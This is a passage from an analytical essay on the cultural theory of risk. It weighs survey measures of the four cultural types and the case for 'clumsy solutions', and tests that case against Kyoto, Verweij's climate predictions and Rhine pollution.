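Where researchers measured fatalism, the results partly fit the theory. French respondents with high fatalism scores were more likely to doubt that they were told the truth about drugs, AIDS and road accidents, and to think that the bodies running and regulating nuclear power were incompetent. Fatalists in Norwich distrusted the government and environmental organisations but put a lot of trust in friends, family and their doctor, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that fatalists trust nobody.

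Surveys probably also miss many fatalists. In Norwich, 57% of the households that interviewers approached refused to take part, and people who see no point in giving an opinion seem especially likely to refuse an hour-long interview about their opinions. The sample also leaned towards the higher social classes, while fatalism scores were higher among people with low incomes and little formal education.

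### Four types, or left and right?

If the types add information beyond the left-right spectrum, hierarchists and individualists should worry about different things. Sjöberg gave Dake's original American scales, except the one for fatalism, to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. He found links with social concerns similar to those Dake had found. The strongest were with concerns that closely resembled the scales' own subject matter. For example, egalitarianism had a correlation of 0.59 with concern about racial injustice.

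He then compared the scales across all 36 concerns. Hierarchy and individualism went with nearly the same concerns, and their two lists of correlations correlated at 0.96. Egalitarians had almost exactly the opposite concerns. A scale of liberal and conservative policy views produced nearly the same pattern, so on this evidence Dake's three scales look a lot like the two ends of a single liberal-conservative scale.

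One small sample, in which 79% were college graduates and about 60% called themselves liberal, is not enough reason to abandon the typology. Correlations between whole lists also tend to be much higher than correlations between people. In the French survey, people's scores for hierarchy and individualism correlated at 0.49, so each explains about a quarter of the variance in the other. Hierarchy correlated with fear of crime, terrorism and natural disasters, while individualism correlated with almost none of the risks. The two types can therefore be told apart, though less clearly than the theory implies.

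Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, stopped trying to measure four separate outlooks and instead places people on two scales of values. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and the other from individualism to communitarianism, the view that society should put the group first. Everyone has one position on each scale, so nobody can count as both a strong egalitarian and a strong hierarchist. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes this approach, called cultural cognition, as one of several ways to test Douglas and Wildavsky's ideas.

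This makes it easier to study how values affect beliefs, which Kahan and others have done in experiments. After reading the same balanced account of nanotechnology, for example, people inclined to doubt environmental dangers concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, while people with the opposite leaning concluded the reverse. In another experiment, people were more likely to accept a distinguished scientist as an expert when his position suited their values. These experiments show that people with different values interpret the same evidence differently, whereas Dake's surveys could only show that values and beliefs go together.

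But cultural cognition drops the fatalist type. It assigns the fatalists' position on Douglas's diagram, high grid and low group, to people who approve of both social rank and self-reliance. A business owner who believes in both is very different from a fatalist, such as a claimant who has stopped appealing because nobody listens. The approach also measures how people think society should be organised, which may have little to do with how they live. Douglas objected that its idea of values was tied too closely to American political disputes and was implicitly unfair to hierarchists.

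Direct comparisons haven't shown any measure to be clearly best. Johnson and Swedlow (2020), in *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, asked Americans to complete Kahan's scales and two measures of the four types, one made of separate items and the other of short paragraphs that each describe a whole outlook. The paragraphs were better at separating hierarchists from individualists. The item scales explained more of the variance in risk judgements after allowing for background characteristics, but no measure was consistently better at getting the direction of the effects right. Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020), in *Cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures*, found that both approaches predicted risk judgements only modestly. They did somewhat better among people who knew more about politics, as one would expect if the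 scales partly record opinions that people learn to group together by following politics.

### What the scales measure

A scale can predict opinions without measuring what its author intended. Swedlow, Ripberger and colleagues (2020), in *Construct Validity of Cultural Theory Survey Measures*, examined three sets of survey questions for this problem. Two of the researchers independently judged each question, using a coding scheme they had developed with advice from several cultural theorists. For the most part, the questions were not recognisably about the theory's concepts and, taken together, did not cover them. Yet the scales performed reasonably well statistically. They correlated with measures they should resemble, were distinct from measures they should differ from, and predicted some attitudes.

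The hierarchy items in the French survey show how this can happen. Two of them are about compulsory national service and stronger armed forces. Agreement with them may well predict fear of crime, but a trade union official could spend his whole career in a steep hierarchy, defend its rules and still oppose both policies. On these items, he would score low on hierarchy. Swedlow and colleagues conclude that researchers can keep using the scales to predict attitudes, but need better ones to test the theory's basic claims.

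Counting how many people belong to each type is harder still, because the count may depend on the questionnaire. *Measuring cultural identities in cultural theory survey research* (Johnson and Swedlow, 2024) studied this question in a panel of 697 Americans.

### Individuals or settings?

Many defenders of cultural theory think the surveys measure the wrong thing. Douglas argued in the 1980s that methods built around individuals would always miss the social influences on how people see risk. Tansey and O'Riordan explain that cultural theorists want to know why a community turns some dangers into political disputes and tolerates others. They cite fourteenth-century Europe, where dirty water was a constant danger but became a political issue only when Christians who were persecuting Jews accused them of poisoning the wells. A survey that asked people to rate the riskiness of water from 1 to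 5 would not have shown why it became a political issue.

This reply counts against Dake's method, but cultural theorists disagree about what should replace it. Marris and colleagues distinguish two versions of the theory. In the stable version, which they associate with Douglas, people seek out the same kind of setting at home, at work and in their free time, and so keep one outlook. A questionnaire should then work reasonably well. In the mobile version, which they associate with Thompson, people change outlook as they move between settings, so the answers someone gives an interviewer at home may reveal little about how she argues at work. Douglas also described people moving between settings, so the two theorists don't divide neatly. In 1993 Dake and Thompson proposed that surveys measure an individual's "orienting dispositions" and that the term "cultural biases" should refer to beliefs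 people hold collectively. They didn't explain how the two are related.

Marris and colleagues tried to connect beliefs with settings by giving the questionnaire to members of three Norwich organisations. They expected to find egalitarians in the Greenhouse, a network of radical environmentalists; hierarchists among the adults who ran Scout groups; and individualists among new business owners recruited through the Chamber of Commerce.

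| Organisation | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 28 | 85% classed as egalitarian under the loosest rule |
| Scouts | 23 | 22% classed as hierarchist under the same rule, though 78% were above the city average on hierarchy |
| Chamber of Commerce | 19 | No leaning towards any type |

The Greenhouse result is striking, but people may have joined because they already held egalitarian beliefs. Cultural theorists can accept this, since they hold that settings and beliefs support each other, but it means the result can't show whether belonging to an egalitarian group makes anyone more egalitarian.

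The business owners are a more revealing case because most had not set out to be entrepreneurs. Some had lost jobs in large organisations such as the police or the water company, some were young people who had never had a formal job, and others were mothers whose children needed less of their time. Marris and colleagues suggest that the owners lacked an individualist outlook because they hadn't chosen self-employment to suit such an outlook. But if settings shape beliefs, people's reasons for entering a setting shouldn't matter for long. All the owners had started recently, so the useful test would have been to question them again a few years later. If bargaining with customers still hadn't moved them towards individualism, that would have counted against the theory.

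A fair test would need to measure social settings separately from beliefs. Observers who knew nothing about the members' opinions could rate sixty workplaces and clubs on grid and group, while other researchers recorded how the members argued when a real decision came up. The central claim would be wrong if tight-knit groups without ranks defended expert authority as often as government departments do. A recurring fifth pattern, with its own way of organising and its own arguments, would count against the claim that there are only four.

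Researchers could also follow the same people between settings. A nurse who defends the chain of command on her ward but demands an equal say at her tenants' meeting would be evidence for the mobile version. If she took the same position in both places, and most other people did too, the stable version would look more plausible. Defenders would have to say beforehand which result they expected, because otherwise they could claim that either one fit the theory.

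### What a policy designer may still assume

A policy designer can't work out what people want from their type. Marris and colleagues asked residents of Norwich how they would make sure that a private chemical factory near their homes was safe. Of the 130 who answered, 83 would rely on a regulator, 30 would set up a residents' group with power over the factory, 13 would rely on being able to sue, and four would hope for the best. Egalitarians were more likely than others to choose the residents' group, as the theory suggests. But individualists were more likely to choose the regulator, so a designer who assumed that they dislike official control and offered them the right to sue would have misjudged them.

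The scales predict broad views about institutions better than they predict ratings of particular risks. In Norwich, they correlated at up to 0.46 with some statements about nature, industry and technology, and Brenot and colleagues noticed the same tendency in other surveys. So people with different outlooks will probably often disagree about who should make a decision, even where they agree about the danger. The designer still has to ask them about the particular decision.

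The types are still a useful checklist of arguments, even if few people fit just one type. A resident may want both a strict inspector and a seat on the committee that appoints him. The designer needs to find out whether anyone has argued for rules, for bargaining and for an equal say, and whether some of those affected have given up on being heard. The surveys give no reason to represent the four types in equal numbers or to weight them equally.

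Recruiting people to make those arguments takes some care. A designer who asks the Chamber of Commerce for the individualist view may get a former civil servant with hierarchist views. Fatalists are harder to find because they are unlikely to answer a questionnaire or volunteer for a panel, and a low response rate may be the only sign of them in a consultation. To hear from them, the designer would have to go to places where people have little say, such as benefits offices or temp agencies, and ask what happened the last time they complained.

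## The argument for clumsy solutions

A designer who hears from people in all four settings ends up with contradictory arguments. In 1988, in a short article about how Americans choose judges, Shapiro proposed the "clumsy institution" as an alternative to the usual advice of deciding which argument is right and setting the others aside. Thompson and Beck (2014), in *Coping with change*, explain that he used the term to stress the good sense in the seemingly messy way the United States fills Supreme Court seats. The president nominates a candidate, senators question the nominee and vote, and interest groups campaign on both sides. The process can produce a judge even though the people involved disagree about what makes a good one.

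Thompson and Verweij later used the four solidarities to identify whose definitions of a problem an institution should keep considering. Verweij, Douglas and colleagues (2006) then restated the argument in *Clumsy solutions for a complex world*, published in a public administration journal.

### What makes a solution clumsy

The definition of clumsiness has shifted. In 2004 Thompson and Verweij defined it as a process in which people from every solidarity speak and the others respond. Verweij and colleagues defined it by content, as a policy that creatively combines all the opposing perspectives. Thompson and Beck divide the process into accessibility, meaning each party can make itself heard, and responsiveness, meaning the others answer instead of dismissing it. They also define clumsiness by its result, with each party getting more of what it wants than it would have by imposing its own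 plan.

A policy can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. An official could design a policy for everyone without consulting anyone, and a good discussion can end in a policy that follows only one side. It makes sense to require both the process and the content but not the result, because if a policy had to benefit everyone to count as clumsy, clumsy solutions would succeed by definition.

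Elegant solutions shut out all but one solidarity. Thompson and Beck blame them on four habits of policy analysis: insisting on a single definition of the problem, separating facts from values, measuring every option on one scale, and choosing the option that scores best. Whoever picks the definition and the scale may already have decided whose concerns count. For example, a study of a new bypass can put a price on the time drivers save, but it has no way to count villagers' objection that nobody consulted them.

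Imagine a street of bars where the neighbours can't sleep. The council wants every bar to close at eleven. The owners want to stay open until three and let customers decide. A residents' association wants fewer bars and an equal say over licences. The tenants above the bars stopped complaining years ago because it never changed anything.

The council could compromise by closing the bars at one, with owners and residents each giving up part of what they want. A consensus would require everyone to agree on what the problem is. Thompson and Verweij think this is impossible, because people in different solidarities start from different premises.

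The council could also combine an eleven o'clock closing time, grants for soundproofing and a complaints website. Even this mix, which looks more like a clumsy solution, isn't one if officials wrote it without answering anybody's objections. A bar owner might have told them that closing at eleven leaves little reason to install soundproofing. A consultation fails in a similar way if the council collects four hundred comments and then adopts its original plan without replying to them, because people have had access but no response.

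A clumsy solution might replace the closing time with a limit on the noise in nearby bedrooms. Bars that stay within the limit could open as late as they like and find their own ways of keeping quiet. Meters in the flats above the bars would record the noise whether or not the tenants complained, and the residents' association could check the readings and call a licence hearing. The council would get a rule it can enforce, the owners later hours, and the residents more sleep.

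Not everyone agrees on how many voices have to take part. *The search for clumsy leaders* (2012), published by the RSA, a British charity that works on social change, calls for the three active solidarities (hierarchy, individualism and egalitarianism) and some recognition of fatalism. The stricter version requires all four. Four voices can form fifteen combinations: four single voices, six pairs, four groups of three, and the full set. An earlier RSA essay describes the fourteen that leave out at least one voice as sub-optimal, though only the four single voices are elegant in the strict sense.

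Thompson and Beck also get fourteen, but they seem to be counting something else. For three voices, they use a three-by-three grid of policy processes and set aside the two extremes, which leaves seven. Doing the same with a four-by-four grid would leave fourteen.

The count of combinations shows how easily a policy can leave someone out, but not that leaving someone out does harm or that all fourteen combinations are equally bad.

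### The argument in four steps

The case for clumsy solutions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People in each solidarity notice something that the others miss.
2. Each solidarity undermines itself without the others.
3. People whom a policy excludes eventually force their way back into the process.
4. Policies that engage people from all four solidarities therefore do better than policies that exclude some of them.

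Verweij and colleagues also argue from fairness. They hold that each perspective expresses how a significant part of the population thinks people should live. If so, excluding one is unfair even when the policy works. Few respondents in the surveys fit a single type, which makes this harder to defend as a claim about four groups of people. But each perspective's argument can still have many supporters, including people who accept more than one.

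### What each perspective notices

Thompson and Verweij support the first premise with three policy stories about climate change. A policy story is a solidarity's account of an issue, with a setting, a villain, heroes and a remedy.

| | Setting | Villain | Heroes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | A fragile planet where everything is connected | An unequal economy driven by profit and growth | Protest groups such as Earth First! | Drastic cuts in rich countries, simpler lives and local decisions |
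| Hierarchical | A shared atmosphere that no country can protect alone | Governments and firms that reject global planning | Dispassionate scientists and civil servants | A formal treaty that states impose on producers and consumers |
| Individualist | A robust and bountiful natural world | Alarmists, and bureaucrats who want bigger budgets | Sceptics and inventors | Innovation, and an end to subsidies that distort markets |

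Each story contains something the others neglect. Hierarchists notice that one country's cuts achieve little if the rest keep emitting as before. Egalitarians notice that rich countries have produced most of the emissions, and individualists notice that cheap clean energy would spread without anyone having to order it. Thompson and Verweij add that people in each solidarity concentrate on the parts of the problem for which they already have a remedy, which helps explain why the stories are partial. It is also a reason to treat the stories with caution, because people may exaggerate the problems that suit their remedy.

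Even if every view is partial, some may be better than others. Two maps of a town may both leave out streets, yet one may be much more useful. Defenders can reply that a clumsy solution must answer each voice but need not give each the same weight. That is fair, but they offer no method for setting the weights, and a council without such a method may end up giving each party a token measure.

### When one side is wrong about the facts

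Thompson and Verweij write that none of the three climate stories is "wrong" in the sense of being implausible. Yet the individualist story, as they reported it in 2004, included doubts about whether the world was warming and whether people were the cause. Treating these doubts as one perspective among several seems to turn factual questions into matters of taste.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pursued this point in a 2020 article about academics who treated the findings of climate science as mere social constructions. He argued that Douglas and Wildavsky had both taken denialist positions on climate change. Part of his evidence was a 2003 article in which Douglas, Thompson and Verweij asked whether global warming endangers the world, wrote that they did not know, and declined to assume that one group's predictions are "inherently more rational or accurate than another's".

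The cultural theorists replied, in a passage Hansson quotes, that the 2003 article was about how citizens and political actors perceive climate change, not the dispute between climatologists and their few critics. They added that their analysis had led them to propose more effective ways of fighting climate change. Hansson responded that the sentence most naturally refers to predictions, such as the prediction that warming endangers the world. His reading fits the passage better, since the authors raise that question just before the sentence.

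But he writes that he did not extend his charge to other cultural theorists or to cultural theory as a whole. Both sides accept that people are changing the climate and that cutting emissions is urgent. Wildavsky separated his theory from his own doubts about environmental dangers. In *But Is It True?* (1995) he wrote that theories like his may explain how people perceive risks but do not belong in working out what those risks will do.

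Thompson and Verweij also limit what people can reasonably dispute, writing in a footnote that a policy argument won't persuade anyone if it requires water to flow uphill. They accept that this limit moves but don't say who should set it, and in 2004 they allowed doubts about global warming. They also list the clear separation of facts and values among four flawed habits of policy analysis, and Thompson and Beck would put "do not" in front of all four. Rejecting that separation makes the objection harder to answer. Values do affect which facts people look for, but a council still has to be able to say that a noise reading is correct whatever the bar owners think of it.

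A better answer is to exclude false claims without excluding the people who make them. If the meters show that the street is loud, an owner who denies it is wrong, but he may still be right that early closing would move the drinkers to the next street. Similarly, someone who was wrong about global temperatures could be right that a particular treaty won't work. This approach does weaken some voices, because their arguments depended heavily on their factual claims. Someone who wanted to wait until scientists knew whether the world was warming loses that reason for waiting once the scientists know.

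### Whether any solidarity can manage alone

To support the second premise, Thompson and Verweij describe what would happen to each active solidarity in its pure form. Egalitarians have no leader and no vote to settle disputes, so they can get stuck searching for consensus or expel dissenters, sometimes violently. They also rule out work that would leave some members richer than others, which keeps production low. Officials in a pure hierarchy face nobody who distrusts them or demands openness, so they become corrupt, arbitrary and slow to innovate. Individualists have no way to enforce contracts, and unless egalitarians protest and officials redistribute, inequalities build up until competition is no longer fair.

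This is a plausible argument about whole societies, but it doesn't show that every policy needs all four solidarities. A country needs both surgeons and farmers, but farmers don't need to take part in surgery. An air traffic control centre can run on ranks and strict procedures while courts, trade unions and competing airlines correct its faults from outside. Even for pure egalitarianism, Thompson and Verweij require only "minimal doses" of the other ways of organising, which is much less than hearing everyone in every decision. Their claim that the four patterns recur at every scale would extend the argument to individual policies if they could establish it. Otherwise, a designer needs some evidence about the particular kind of decision.

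Fatalism is an exception to the premise. Thompson and Verweij acknowledge in another footnote that it can sustain itself, as when people in poverty trust nobody and so never build the ties that might help them. Verweij and colleagues omit this exception from their 2006 abstract, where they write that each perspective needs all of the others.

### Whether excluded people come back

The third premise is about politics. Thompson and Verweij argue that a democratic government loses legitimacy if it ignores one of the voices, and that dissenters eventually force their way into the policy process. Their examples are the protests around the World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle and the riots at the G8 summit in Genoa.

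Both groups of protesters attracted a lot of attention, which is not the same as influencing policy. The examples are also selective, because people who never manage to return leave little trace. And "eventually" can be a long time. If the bar owners get their way and the residents need ten years to win in court, the owners may be satisfied with their elegant solution.

The premise also depends on excluded people having votes, courts, strikes or the freedom to protest. Whether these will still work once AI has replaced much of what people do is a separate question. Thompson and Verweij limit the claim to democracies and find it difficult to see how undemocratic regimes could produce clumsy solutions. Even in a democracy, this argument mainly gives a government a reason to include people who can cause trouble. It gives little reason to include the tenants above the bars, who have given up.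 The argument from fairness is stronger for them.

### From the premises to better policy

The three premises don't guarantee the conclusion. Even if each party has noticed something important, a good plan from one of them may still work better than the combination, because negotiation takes time and the resulting measures can interfere with each other.

In the worst case, the measures cancel out. Suppose the council pays bars to stay open late to please the owners, and charges them a levy for opening late to please the residents. The street stays as noisy as before and the town has more paperwork. Defenders of clumsiness can say that responsiveness should prevent this, because the council has to answer residents who ask why it is paying bars to stay open late.

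That works best when the parties want different things. The bedroom noise limit is attractive because it can give the owners the longer hours they want and still let the residents sleep. But engineers either flood a valley for a dam or leave it dry, and listening can't satisfy both sides if one cares only about the dam and the other only about the valley. Thompson and Beck hold that everyone can do better than by winning outright, which usually requires an option that nobody had thought of. In their main example, Arsenal Football Club found a new site for its stadium only after residents had blocked its first plan. Thompson and Beck acknowledge that this solution came about by accident, and not every dispute has such an alternative.

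Critics may also suspect that cultural theorists call a policy clumsy once they know it succeeded. Thompson and Beck describe one collection of case studies as "elegant failures and clumsy successes". A fair test would also need cases of elegant success and clumsy failure.

Thompson and Beck accept that elegant solutions work for "tame" problems, such as the hole in the ozone layer, but recommend clumsy ones for wicked problems. In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described wicked problems as having features such as uncertain causes, decisions that are hard to reverse and no point at which the work is finished. Solving for Pattern's *Clumsy solutions to wicked problems* (2013) says that people at best "re-solve" such problems over and over.

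This distinction between tame and wicked problems can bring back the difficulty it was meant to remove. Thompson and Beck write that it is usually enough to check whether people hold incompatible definitions of the problem that fail to converge as policymaking gets under way, but nobody can observe this at the start. If a plan built on one definition works and its opponents come to accept it, the problem will look tame, whereas if they keep fighting, it will look wicked and the plan's failure will seem to confirm the theory. The longer list of features is safer, provided that analysts apply it before they know the outcome.

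Verweij (2022), in *Clumsy solutions and climate change*, responds more directly by breaking the concept's application to climate change into seven predictions. They concern, among other things, the fate of the Kyoto Protocol, the feasibility of international emissions trading and the possibility of making renewable energy competitive. He concludes that all seven have held up. This is a better kind of evidence because predictions can fail, but Verweij is grading a theory he helped develop. Some of the predictions are also weak tests of clumsiness, since an engineer could have expected cheaper solar panels without knowing anything about solidarities. A more convincing test would have researchers rate fifty policies for clumsiness from records of how governments made them, without knowing the results, and only then compare how well the policies worked.

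### A voice for people who have given up

Thompson and Verweij describe only three stories about climate change because fatalism "has no voice; if it had it would not be fatalistic". Later in the same paper, they define clumsy institutions as those that exclude none of the voices and list the fatalist's question, "why bother?", as one of four. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because an institution can't include a voice that doesn't exist.

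The easiest solution is to ask for three voices. That would give seven possible combinations, six of which leave somebody out. The RSA comes close to asking for three voices when it calls for the three active solidarities and recognition of fatalism. But recognition means that other people speak for the fatalists, and those people will probably use their own terms. Egalitarians may describe the tenants above the bars as victims of inequality, council officials may describe them as clients who need a service, and the bar owners may point out that the tenants are free to move.

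Thompson and Beck call the fatalist voice "somewhat muted", which is more realistic than calling it absent. They also count the fans who walk to Arsenal's matches among the beneficiaries of the new stadium, because those fans could never have reached a ground outside the borough. But people can benefit from a decision without having any part in it.

People in a fatalist setting rarely speak up, but they can answer questions. A tenant who thinks complaining is pointless can explain that she called the council four times and no one came, which the organised parties may not know. If the council acts on what she tells it, she has some reason to stop being a fatalist. So an institution can't both respond well to fatalists and keep them as a permanent voice. The requirement makes more sense as a test of whether the outcome leaves anyone affected with good reason to say "why bother?"

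This reading fits badly with another part of the theory. Thompson and Verweij argue that the other three solidarities need some fatalism. On their account, hierarchical control depends on people who accept it without question, outrage at how others treat these people keeps egalitarians together, and competition needs a steady supply of losers. A policy that really helped the fatalists would remove this support. The claim may only be an unflattering description of how societies work, and a plausible one, but it would be a strange reason to keep some people resigned.

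The RSA divides each perspective into an engaged form and an antagonistic one. For fatalism, it lists the engaged form as "respectful, compliant" and the antagonistic form as "cynical, resistant". A cynical tenant is more likely than a compliant one to say that the complaints line doesn't work, though a manager may prefer the compliant one.

### Three routes to a clumsy solution

Thompson and Verweij offer three ways of reaching clumsy solutions, one for each active solidarity.

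Egalitarians want everyone involved to deliberate as equals until they find a solution all can accept. Nobody should have more information, training or rhetorical skill than anyone else, or use the debate to pursue private interests. These conditions are very demanding. On the street of bars, the owners can afford a lawyer but the tenants can't, so the council would have to provide the tenants with advice, and probably with childcare on the evening of the meeting. The owners would also have to stop thinking about their profits, which seems unlikely. Because the deliberation has to end in agreement, it could also become the kind of search for consensus that can paralyse egalitarian groups. People can avoid this if they agree on what to do while still disagreeing about why.

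On the hierarchical route, policymakers and scientific experts listen carefully to ordinary people, weigh the evidence, discard the weak arguments and design the solution themselves. This assumes that most people are not informed or well-meaning enough to balance all the perspectives. It requires experts who can understand views they don't share, and someone who can correct them when they fail to. It has an advantage on questions of fact, because somebody has the job of checking whether a claim is true. But an expert may discard an argument because it came from someone without qualifications, and the tunnel vision that Thompson and Verweij expect in hierarchies would make this mistake hard to notice.

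Individualists would rely on rivalry between organisations with different outlooks, under rules that force each to respond to the others' criticism and show that it is unfounded. The organisations don't have to agree about anything, and the solution may be one that nobody planned. A licence hearing works somewhat like this if an owner has to answer the residents' evidence before the bar can stay open. This approach needs enforceable rules and some balance of power. The owner has no reason to answer the evidence if the licence is certain anyway, or if the residents can't afford to attend and present it.

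Fatalists have no route of their own, so they would depend on the organisers of the other three routes to seek them out, or on arrangements that work without their taking part, like the bedroom meters.

More practically, the RSA suggests letting people who share a perspective develop a proposal that works for them before bringing the groups together. It argues that each perspective draws strength partly from its own logic and partly from hostility to the others, and that people engage better when they rely on the logic. This could help the residents arrive with a workable plan instead of a list of grievances. But a group that meets alone could also become more certain that everyone else is wrong, so the organisers would need to bring the groups together while they are still willing to change their proposals.

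Thompson and Verweij think that none of the three routes will succeed alone and that each situation needs its own combination. *Messy institutions for wicked problems* (Ney and Verweij, 2015) later applied cultural theory to the many decision-making procedures that others have proposed for wicked problems, to examine how best to organise such dialogues.

Someone still has to choose the combination, and the parties will disagree about that too. The residents will want an open meeting, the council will want a study, and the owners will want a hearing where they can challenge the evidence. The council would probably have to act first, because only it can grant licences. That gives hierarchy an initial advantage, which the other parties can reduce if they have the power to reopen the choice of procedure later.

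## How clumsy solutions have fared in practice

Cultural theorists have used the idea of a clumsy solution to explain why a climate treaty struggled and why industry along one river pollutes less than industry around a group of lakes. In both cases, other people had made the policies. In the Italian town of Nocera Inferiore, some of the theorists designed the process themselves, so that case comes closest to a trial of the method.

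### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set a target for industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to 5.2% below the 1990 level. It could take effect only after countries responsible for at least 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions had ratified it. After the United States and Australia refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia.

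Thompson and Verweij wrote in June 2004 that the attempt to ratify the Kyoto Protocol had "finally collapsed" in December 2003, when it became clear that Russia would go on opposing it. They thought the treaty had been doomed from the start because its designers had treated a stable climate as an expensive good that only a formal agreement among all governments could provide, and hardly any costly global treaty had ever been both ratified and carried out. In their view, negotiators should have looked for ways to make cutting emissions cheap or even profitable through competition.

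Five months later Russia gave up its opposition. The treaty came into force on 16 February 2005, as Verweij (2006) acknowledged in *Is the Kyoto Protocol Merely Irrelevant, or Positively Harmful*. The argument had now shifted to how little good the treaty did, as the chapter's title shows. In a talk in April 2008, Verweij argued that it hindered efforts to curb climate change. Steve Rayner, an anthropologist who had developed cultural theory with Douglas and Thompson, made a similar argument. In *The Wrong Trousers*, Prins and Rayner (2007) wrote that Kyoto had failed and had given a worried public the illusion of action.

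Changing an argument when the facts change is reasonable, but the new claim is much harder to disprove than the old one, because almost any treaty disappoints someone, whereas anyone can check whether a treaty has come into force. Prins and Rayner also announced the failure in 2007, a year before the period in which countries had to meet their targets began.

The later record gives the critics some support. Peake (2010), in *Turbulence in the Climate Regime*, noted that global emissions had risen by about a third over nearly 25 years of climate diplomacy, and might have been 5 to 10% higher without it. Several countries were on course to miss their targets, and Canada, which was far from meeting its own, withdrew in 2011. The countries that stayed in formally met their targets, but some did so by buying credits from abroad, and emissions in Russia and its neighbours had already fallen because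 their heavy industry collapsed after 1990.

Others see Kyoto as a necessary first attempt. IES's *Science communication* accepts that the treaty missed its own goals but argues that later progress would have been impossible without it. Neither side can prove its case, since nobody can observe thirty years of climate policy without Kyoto, but the statement of June 2004 was specific enough to check, and it was wrong.

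Another problem with using Kyoto as evidence is that someone who judged only by its content could call it a clumsy failure, while cultural theorists treat it as an elegant one, built on the hierarchical belief in global planning. Besides setting binding targets, Kyoto let countries trade emission credits, the sort of tool individualists like. LibreTexts' *A Brief History of Climate Diplomacy* explains that the targets applied to 38 advanced industrialised countries and that poorer countries had none, which reflects the egalitarian point that the rich had caused most of the damage.

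One possible answer is that Prins and Rayner describe the carbon market as one that governments tried to create from the top down, so it was perhaps a hierarchist's idea of a market. That description is fair, but it sets a stricter standard than whether a policy uses something from each solidarity. An emissions cap with trading lets firms find their own ways to meet it, much as the noise limit does for the street of bars, so if the noise limit is clumsy in content, it is hard to see why the cap isn't.

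### Verweij's seven predictions

The seven climate predictions that Verweij judged in 2022 to have held vary a lot in how easily events could have refuted them.

| Subject of the prediction | Could events refute it? | Record up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The main perspectives on how to resolve climate change | Hardly, because analysts do the sorting themselves | People still argue for treaties, for innovation and for simpler lives |
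| The fate of the Kyoto Protocol | Yes, in the form of June 2004 | In force from 2005, with a small and disputed effect on emissions |
| The feasibility of international emissions trading | Yes, once "international" has a definition | No single world market, but a lasting European one |
| The possibility of making renewable energy competitive | Only in part, since a possibility has no deadline | Wind and solar are often the cheapest new sources of electricity |
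| The need for domestic government action to achieve this | With difficulty, since almost every large market had subsidies | Public support in Germany and China came before much of the fall in solar prices |
| The effectiveness of a non-binding global treaty | Only with an agreed measure of effectiveness | Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, but global emissions kept rising |
| The need to explore adaptation, carbon capture and geoengineering | No, because it is a recommendation | Adaptation is now routine in climate policy, while geoengineering remains contested |

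The first prediction is weak. Thompson and Verweij themselves expected the precise policies and arguments to keep changing while the few underlying perspectives stayed the same, so an analyst can fit almost any new argument into one of the old perspectives. A politician who calls global warming a hoax and also wants tariffs and coal subsidies might count as an individualist because of the first opinion and as something else because of the others.

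Emissions trading is a better test. Prins and Rayner argued that no government had ever successfully created a global commodity market by decree. They pointed to abuses in the Clean Development Mechanism, through which rich countries paid for emission cuts in poorer ones. Payments for burning off HFCs, which are powerful industrial greenhouse gases, would take up two thirds of the mechanism's money to 2012. They also cited a British parliamentary committee that could find no proof that the first phase of the European Union's trading scheme had cut emissions.

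The sceptics were right about a global carbon market, which still doesn't exist, although governments finished the rules for trading under the Paris Agreement in 2024. The European market did better than they expected. The EU tightened it several times, and by 2024 the power stations and factories in it emitted roughly half as much as in 2005, though subsidies for renewable energy explain some of that fall. Governments created this market from above, and around thirty countries with strong shared institutions have run it for two decades.

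The prediction about a non-binding treaty is harder to assess. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments produced what Peake calls a letter of intent. It attracted 140 parties responsible for about 80% of global emissions, compared with 30% for Kyoto. The 2015 Paris Agreement is similar in that each country sets its own target and nobody can force it to comply. Almost every country joined, which is unsurprising given how little the treaty demands. The United States was also able to leave in 2020, return in 2021 and leave again in January 2026. Emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025, though forecasts of future warming are lower than they were before Paris. A defender of Verweij could fairly reply that Canada left Kyoto even though that treaty was binding.

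Several of the seven also look more like a policy programme than a forecast. In 2007 Prins and Rayner were already urging governments to build trading schemes from the bottom up, invest in energy research and spend more on adaptation. They complained that Kyoto's supporters had made it almost taboo to discuss adaptation. Their advice may well have been good, but people following advice, or later agreeing with it, isn't quite the same as a prediction coming true.

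Of the seven, only the predictions about Kyoto and emissions trading could clearly have proved the theorists wrong. The Kyoto prediction failed in its original form, and the emissions trading prediction has a mixed record. None of this shows that clumsy climate policies work better than elegant ones, because nobody compared the two.

### The Rhine and the Great Lakes

The second case, the Rhine, at least includes a comparison. The river was one of the most polluted in the world for decades, and it has since become much cleaner. In *Why Is the River Rhine Cleaner than the Great Lakes*, Verweij (2000) compared industrial discharges into the Rhine with those into the Great Lakes of North America. The discharges into the lakes were more toxic, even though the laws and international agreements there were stricter.

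His explanation begins with the companies along the Rhine, which voluntarily invested in water protection. These investments achieved more than the considerable efforts that American law produced. Some chemical companies cut their toxic effluents by more than the law required. Governments along the river quarrelled in international talks about measures that each was already taking at home.

Verweij argues that firms around the lakes behaved differently because water politics there was more adversarial, an explanation he summarized in *Rejoinder: eight misrepresentations and a confession*. He attributes the adversarial politics to national political culture, the design of the international regimes, and the relations among companies, environmental groups and the branches of government. He regards differences in legal institutions as only a small part of the explanation.

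This could work by changing how a company expects to deal with campaigners. If it expects to face them in court, it has good reason to do exactly what its permit says and to keep its engineers away from them. If it expects to talk to them for years, it may gain more by fixing a problem before they complain.

The four solidarities fit this case only roughly. Governments and river commissions represented hierarchy, firms individualism, and environmental groups egalitarianism, but fatalists had no obvious role. More importantly, the three active voices were also present around the Great Lakes, where American campaigners had powerful legal tools. So if Verweij is right, the case offers little evidence about the benefit of including more voices. It supports the other half of clumsiness, the requirement that the parties answer one another.

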